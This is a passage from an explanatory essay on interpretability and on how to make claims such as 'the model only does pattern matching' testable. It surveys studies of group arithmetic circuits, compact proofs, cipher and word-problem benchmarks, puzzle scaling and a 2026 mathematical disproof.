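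Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points. Its input from a depends only on where a's inverse moves the first point. The elements whose inverses move that point to the same place form a coset, so this input is constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. The neuron's weights still come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed.

Wu and colleagues unify the two earlier accounts by giving a formula for the weights of each neuron, so their account covers the evidence for both while being more specific about the steps. Saying that the networks "exploit the structure of the group" would have been an easy way to unify the two, but that phrase would fit almost any successful network.

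### Turning an explanation into a proof

A formula for the weights also allows a stricter test, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed this test on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

Nobody needs an explanation to do this by brute force. For S₅, a program can run the network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of elements and count the right answers. But brute force is impossible for a network with too many inputs to list, and a good explanation should make the proof shorter. The program that Wu and colleagues wrote works roughly as follows:

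1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of elements, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pair as correct only if the margin is larger than this limit allows the difference to be.

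The explanation saves time because the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the program can calculate it once. This follows from a symmetry in the idealised network, where the score of c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹ (a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ are the inverses of a and b). As c varies, this expression takes the same 120 values for every pair, and it is the identity when c is the right answer.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It leads to an idealised network so different from the real one that the program can confirm few answers or none. A trained alignment map is much less safe, because it can make up for a false explanation. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues wouldn't help here, since building it requires information about every input and so saves no computation over brute force.

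For S₅, the proof by Wu and colleagues ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This favours their account, although someone else might find a better proof based on one of the earlier explanations.

For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or it may be right but too approximate to give a high guarantee. Real weights differ slightly from the idealised ones, and the program has to allow for the worst possible combination of these differences. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies such errors as a key obstacle because they have no structure that a proof could use. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence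 against it. So far, the proofs support the claim of a shared algorithm for less than half of the networks it is meant to cover.

### A more abstract algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the networks they studied, including transformers and simpler designs, carry out one abstract algorithm for modular addition, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Earlier researchers had taken differences between neurons as evidence that networks learn different algorithms for this task.

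The ordinary theorem says we can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each remainder leaves several possibilities, but together they leave only one. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so this method resembles how networks identify a rearrangement in Stander and colleagues' account.

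If n is prime, such as 113, the group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so its only exact cosets are single numbers and the whole group. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets and report that neurons are active only on these.

The algorithm covers networks that other researchers had treated as different, but partly by leaving open how individual neurons carry it out. As with the two kinds of induction head, condition (C) doesn't determine whether one abstract pattern is better than several detailed ones.

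The abstract claim still implies a prediction that could fail. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer need a number of features that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. If n goes from 100 to 10,000, the number of features should roughly double instead of growing a hundredfold. Their experiments confirmed the prediction. Testing it requires networks trained with many different values of n, because the theory gives a rate of growth and not an exact number.

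## Testing catch-all claims such as "the model does pattern matching"

Some claims about whole models, such as "it's only pattern matching" or "it only predicts the next word", are much less definite than the claim that many networks run one algorithm, which specifies the algorithm. Such a claim may be precise enough to test or may be a catch-all, depending on what the words mean.

### Three meanings of "pattern matching"

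People use the phrase in at least three senses:

- **Copying stored text**: the model reproduces passages from its training text, perhaps with small changes.
- **Relying on surface cues**: the model responds to wording that usually goes with a certain answer, even when the question calls for a different one.
- **Using a learned regularity**: the model applies something it picked up in training.

Suppose a model correctly adds 48,317 and 25,906. If "pattern matching" means only copying, the sum must appear somewhere in the model's training text. If it means relying on surface cues, the model may give an answer of about the right length but should often get the digits wrong. If it means using any learned regularity, it also covers a model that adds column by column, since "carry the one" is a regularity in the training text. This last sense is the catch-all, because it would also cover a model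 that had learned a wrong rule.

Arguments often switch between different senses of "pattern matching". For example, someone shows that surface cues mislead a model and concludes that it only matches patterns. When the model then solves an unfamiliar problem, they reply that it matched a more abstract pattern.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models search for the closest data seen in training. They add that models go beyond memorising words and can match "more abstract reasoning steps", but still fall short of formal reasoning. We can't tell which successes would count against this suggestion unless we know how abstract these steps can be.

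"It only predicts the next word" is ambiguous too. It correctly describes the first phase of training, but developers then train models in other ways, for example by rewarding correct solutions to reasoning problems. It also describes how models produce text, one token at a time, but they do this whether the text is a valid proof or nonsense. It could also mean that a model uses only statistics about which words follow which. This claim would rule out many possibilities, but it needs evidence about what happens inside the model.

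### The redescription fallacy

Critics of language models often argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because it can be described in simple, low-level terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this the "redescription fallacy" and compares it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. By the same reasoning, brains couldn't think, because they are collections of neurons firing.

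Written out in full, the argument is:

- A language model only predicts the next word.
- Nothing that only predicts the next word can reason.
- Therefore, a language model can't reason.

This argument is valid, but critics usually leave out the middle line, which is the one that needs support. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite relevant mathematical results suggesting that transformers, the standard design for language models, can't solve certain classes of problem. But extra memory, such as room to write down intermediate steps, can ease these limits. The middle line might therefore be true of a model that has to answer immediately but false of the same model when it can write out its steps.

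Experiments have overturned at least one similar assumption, that neural networks cannot systematically recombine familiar parts, as critics long argued. The SCAN test checks this ability by having a network translate new commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Early networks did poorly, but according to Millière and Buckner, many later transformers achieved good or even perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests. The two argue that knowing a model's design, size, training text and training objective is often not enough to tell what it can do, so researchers also have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.

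The best defence of deflationary claims uses them to predict where models will have difficulty, not to prove that models lack a capacity. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They compare these difficulties to human back pain, which biologists have linked to our descent from four-legged animals. This ancestry doesn't prevent us from walking upright, but it helps explain the problems we have when we do.

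A defender can also appeal to simplicity, but this only helps descriptions that make predictions. If a modest description of a model predicts everything it does, we have no reason to credit the model with more. "It uses learned regularities" doesn't make any predictions, so the appeal doesn't support it.

### What next-word prediction forbids

McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from the fact that language models learn by predicting Internet text. Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They should also do better when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. All three predictions should hold even for tasks with a fixed procedure and one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

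One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Someone who knows the procedure can decode any message, however strange.

To see why probability might still matter, we can treat decoding as a search for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, the model should choose the output that maximises:

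P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model knows the cipher imperfectly. It gives the first factor a value of 0.9 for the correct message and 0.1 for a wrong but more ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 20 times as probable in general, multiplying the two factors gives it a relative score of 2, compared with 0.9 for the correct message, so the model chooses the wrong one. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for the wrong sentence, and that sentence's general probability wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues use this reasoning to describe the problem a model faces, and don't claim that models calculate the two factors.

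For the tests of output probability, they took 100 sentences from a news service and made two less probable versions of each. One version replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the other also shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of the results for GPT-4. (Pig Latin is a word game that moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "ay".)

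| Prediction | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tasks are easier | Translate into ordinary Pig Latin or a rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Probable answers are easier | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Probable answers are easier | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Probable inputs are easier, but less so | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Equal accuracy in the two columns would have counted against the predictions. The errors also looked as expected. Given a message encoded with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

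These results support the claim that probability affects accuracy, but count against the claim that GPT-4 only produced likely text. A system that only guessed probable sentences would almost never produce "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 13% of such messages, so it must also have used information about the cipher.

### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems before answering, which might have removed the influence of next-word prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1.

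Output probability still affected o1's accuracy, which on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also used more tokens to work out improbable answers in all four tasks tested.

The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed with o1, which scored about the same on both versions of each task in the original tests. For example, it scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tests had become too easy to reveal a difference. When they made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

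This move is risky because someone could explain away any missing gap by calling the test too easy. In this case, the 2023 paper had already limited its predictions to tasks on which models make mistakes. To keep the claim testable for newer models, researchers should say beforehand how many mistakes a model has to make before they would expect a gap.

### A definition of pattern matching with a boundary

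In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define "pattern matching" so that we can calculate in advance what it excludes. By their definition, a model does pattern matching when it treats two parts of an input as interchangeable because they have led to the same results in the training data.

Suppose each question names a person, a relation and a fact, and that Ann's mother is also Carl's sister. The training data lists Leeds as the birthplace of both "Ann's mother" and "Carl's sister", but lists an employer only for "Carl's sister". A model can fill this gap by replacing "Ann's mother" with "Carl's sister". But two different women could both come from Leeds, so one shared result is weak evidence. Chang and colleagues therefore count two parts as interchangeable only if they appear in at least some number k of shared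 contexts and give the same result every time.

The *coverage* of a dataset consists of all the inputs we can reach from a training example through a chain of such swaps. Pattern matching in this sense can't reliably give the right answer outside the coverage. The coverage depends only on the data and k, so researchers can work it out before they train or test any model.

Chang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. In the two-step task, a model receives three items and must output

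t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Here f₁ combines the first two items into an intermediate result, and f₂ combines that result with the third. The researchers filled in both functions at random. With 50 possible items and 10,000 training examples, models learned examples supported by many shared contexts much faster than those supported by few. On examples outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the same as guessing.

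That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each test question outside the coverage relied on at least one entry of f₁ or f₂ that never appeared in training. The entries were random, so any learner would have had to guess the missing ones.

Their theorem about the amount of data is more informative. With n possible items, a learner that relies on pattern matching needs about nᶜ training examples to master every new combination of familiar steps, where

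c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent c is 2 if k is 1, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. In experiments with GPT-2 models it was 2.26, so doubling the number of items multiplied the data needed by about 4.8. Since k isn't known for a real model, any value from 2 up to 2.5 would have fitted the theory. But the theory also implies that a larger model should not need less data, and the exponent did stay about the same when model size increased from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

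The definition also predicts failure on another task, in which x₂ affects the final step directly as well as through f₁. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂, so a pattern matcher should not learn to treat them alike. Models did badly on this task even when they had seen most of the possible combinations. Training them to write out the intermediate result helped but did not remove the problem.

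This sense of "pattern matching" is much narrower than "using a learned regularity". Chang and colleagues list other ways to generalise that don't count as pattern matching, such as learning that the order of two inputs never matters, or reusing one operation at several steps. So a model that infers 5 + 3 from 3 + 5 because it has learned that order doesn't matter in addition is not matching patterns in their sense.

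The definition is hard to apply to a commercial chatbot because it covers only inputs of fixed length with a single-token answer and requires access to the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the definition also explains some known failures of language models, such as learning that "B is a parent of A" without being able to infer that "A is a child of B". These explanations are plausible, but they support the definition less than the predictions about the artificial tasks do, because other researchers had already found the failures.

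### Arithmetic from many small rules

A model's internals can also show which sense of "pattern matching" fits it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", to find out whether the models had memorised the answers or learned a general procedure.

Swapping in activity from a different sum showed which components of Llama3-8B were important. Keeping only these components and replacing the rest with average values preserved 96% of the model's performance on a measure based on the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

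Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, one of the numbers is even. Each rule adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their categories of heuristics covered 91% of the most important neurons.

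If this account is right, disabling the neurons for one rule should mainly affect the sums that rule applies to. On average, accuracy on those sums fell by 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still solved many of the affected sums because several rules support each answer. Disabling neurons from all the rules that applied to a sum lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

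They also tested two explanations for the model's mistakes. One was that too few rules apply to the sums it got wrong, but on average these sums had more relevant neurons than the sums it got right. The other was that the rules give the right answer too little support, and the evidence slightly favoured this.

So these models do not just copy stored sums, nor do they add column by column as children learn to do. Both of these false accounts would count as "using a learned regularity", and so would the true one. As with induction heads, specifying the steps makes the true account more stringent.

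The result is limited by the researchers' choice of rule categories, since a network may divide up numbers in ways that people don't recognise. The models also treated each number up to some limit as a single token and had to answer immediately. A model that reads digits separately or writes out its working could use another method.

### Word problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* is one of the best-known studies in favour of the pattern-matching view. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, and turned them into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Changing the names and numbers should make no difference to a model that reasons formally, but a model that imitates solutions from its training text might do worse. They also made questions harder by adding clauses, and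 tested whether an irrelevant clause would mislead the models.

In one such question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185.

The table shows average accuracy for four of the models.

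| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The strongest evidence that a model is reciting solutions would be a large fall in accuracy when only the names and numbers in a question change. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, so this test gives no reason to think it was reciting them. o1-preview also did no worse when its questions had two extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that o1's better results may come from improved training, but conclude that it has similar limitations because irrelevant clauses still misled it. Their case would be stronger if they had specified beforehand which results would show that a model was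 not matching patterns.

Some of the smaller falls may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the original questions are a sample too. For example, if a model has an 85% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.3 points is not surprising. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that the results are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions.

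The irrelevant clauses caused much larger falls, which sampling error can't explain. But some of them may not have been clearly irrelevant. A person might wonder why the question mentions small kiwis unless Oliver is supposed to leave them out.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 questions. Accuracy on the full set fell about as much as in the original study. On the approved questions, the post reports drops of 0 to 2 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

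GPT-4o did well on the approved questions even though it dates from 2024, so the improvement came from choosing different questions, not just from newer models. This is good evidence that merely adding an extra number doesn't mislead these models. It doesn't fully answer the original criticism, because language models may share a tendency to read too much into irrelevant details. If they do, GPT-5.5 could have labelled as "ambiguous" exactly the clauses that mislead other models, even if most people would ignore them. A second model approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed, but the falls were close to zero with either selection. Having people judge the clauses would be a better check.

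### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked whether reasoning models can generalise or only use "different forms of pattern matching". They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size, and checked every move with a simulator.

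Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to about zero on large puzzles. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens to think, although most were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

Accuracy can collapse even when a model uses the right method. Suppose a model follows the correct procedure but makes a mistake on 1% of its moves. It would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 8% of the time with eight (255 moves), and almost never with ten. This also fits the finding that providing the procedure didn't help, because such a model already knows it.

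Other results are harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time but failed a version of River Crossing that takes only 11 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large examples of River Crossing on the web. This gives the pattern-matching claim some content, and researchers could test it by counting examples of each puzzle in training text and using the counts to predict which puzzles a model will fail.

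*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the study mistook other limits for limits on reasoning. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so failing to solve those puzzles is not a mistake. The comment also argued that models reached limits on the length of their answers.

Whether length matters depends on how often a model has to write out its moves. According to *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the format required the whole sequence at each step. For eight disks, the model would have to write 32,640 moves, which would exceed the 64,000-token limit even at two tokens per move. Writing the 255 moves once would take only a few thousand tokens.

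Researchers can design the test so that length matters less. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a version for Gemini 2.5 Pro that splits the Tower of Hanoi into smaller problems, so no single answer has to be long. Researchers can also ask for a short program that prints the moves, which tests whether the model can produce the procedure without requiring it to carry out the procedure hundreds of times.

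Neither objection explains the failure on the 11-move puzzle, which is solvable and has a short answer. So the study found a real weakness in these models, but its main result, the collapse on large puzzles, has several possible causes. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may not share the weakness.

### A new proof as a test

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*).

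The table asks whether this result counts against each version of the claim.

| Claim | Does the disproof count against it? | Would failure have fitted it too? |
|---|---|---|
| The model only copies stored text. | Yes. Nobody had disproved the conjecture before, so there was no disproof to copy. | Yes |
| The model relies only on surface cues. | Yes, unless somebody can name a cue that would lead to a valid proof. | Yes |
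| The model uses learned regularities. | No. Methods of proof are learned regularities. | Yes |
| The model produces one token at a time. | No. It could write any proof this way. | Yes |
| Models do better when the answer is probable. | No. One success is not a comparison. | Yes |
| The model only makes swaps within its coverage. | Unclear without a version of the definition for long proofs and access to the training data. | Yes |
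| Llama3-8B does short sums with a bag of heuristics. | No. It concerns another model and another task. | Yes |

Failure would have fitted every claim, because mathematicians had also failed to settle the question for 80 years. The claims differ in whether the model's success could count against them. The claims that it copies or relies on surface cues ruled out this success, so they were wrong about this model. The claims that it uses learned regularities or produces one token at a time were compatible with either outcome. The claims about probable answers and short sums do rule some things out, but researchers have to look for those things elsewhere.

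The reply that the model found the proof by trying huge numbers of possibilities is a different claim and needs its own evidence. In another 2026 result, somebody used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

Another reply is that the model only recombined known techniques. That may be true, but mathematicians do this too. To show that this limits models, a critic would have to name a kind of result that recombining known techniques could not produce.

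### "The model really understands"

The opposite claim, that "the model really understands", can be just as empty. If a model disproves a conjecture, supporters of the claim can say that it understands mathematics. If it subtracts the small kiwis, they can say that it understood the question but took a reasonable hint, and if it fails at the Tower of Hanoi, that it understood the puzzle but ran out of space. The Erdős result therefore doesn't support this claim or refute "the model uses learned regularities", because neither claim ruled out success or failure.

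Each of these excuses could be correct, and researchers can test some of them. They can reword the question so that it gives no hint, or ask for a shorter answer. If the model still makes the mistake, they can reject that excuse.

"Understands" can also be defined more narrowly, by what happens inside the model. For instance, someone might say that a model understands the steps of a task if it represents each intermediate result the same way, however it reached that result. Chang and colleagues tested this by checking whether different inputs with the same intermediate result produced similar activity. The inputs did so in the ordinary two-step task, but not in the task where x₂ affects the answer in two ways, even after very long training had raised accuracy to 96%. So the model gave mostly correct answers without understanding the steps in this sense, which accuracy alone would not have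 revealed.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose somebody says that a model, M, "only does pattern matching" when it solves word problems. To test this, we first have to choose a sense of the phrase. The kiwi example suggests surface cues. We then need to list the cues, state what M does when it meets one, and say which problems the claim covers. The result might be:

*On problems that M otherwise solves, it subtracts an irrelevant number if a phrase from our list goes with that number, even when the question says that every item counts.*

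Researchers would write the list before testing M, and it might include "smaller than average" and "slightly damaged". As an argument pattern, the claim becomes:

| Line | Schematic sentence | Classification | With the letters filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without the added clause, M gives the correct answer, R, to problem P. | Premise | M answers 190. |
| 2 | The added clause links the number N to a phrase on the list. | Premise | Five kiwis are "smaller than average". |
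| 3 | M subtracts any number that such a clause links to a listed phrase. | Premise | M subtracts five. |
| 4 | Therefore, M answers R − N. | Deduced from 1–3 | M answers 185. |

The filling instructions allow only school-level word problems for P and irrelevant numbers for N. People who haven't seen M's answers should check that each number is irrelevant. The pattern predicts a particular wrong answer, so other wrong answers don't support it.

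We also need a rival explanation that predicts something different. One possibility is that M treats the clause as a hint from the person asking. Four versions of the problem help to separate the two:

| Added text | If M follows the cue | If M takes the clause as a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 |
| Five were smaller than average. | 185 | 185 |
| Five were smaller than average. Count every kiwi, whatever its size. | 185 | 190 |
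| Five had a sticker on them. | 190 | 190, or 185 if M takes this as a hint too |

The third version matters most because its question rules out the hint. Models rarely do anything every time, so researchers should replace "any number" in line 3 with a rate. With 200 problems, for example, they might decide beforehand that the claim fails if M answers R − N to fewer than 40 of the third versions. They should also compare M's count of R − N answers with how often it makes the same mistake in the sticker version, in case it sometimes subtracts whatever the wording.

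If M gives R − N to 90 of the third versions and 5 of the sticker versions, we have good evidence that the listed phrases mislead it. We still don't have evidence that M *only* follows such cues, since it solved all the problems without them. If M gives R − N to only three of the third versions, the claim is false for these problems. Its supporters might say that M matched a pattern for questions in which size doesn't matter. That is a new claim, and before the next test they would have to say which questions it covers and what answer they expect M to give.
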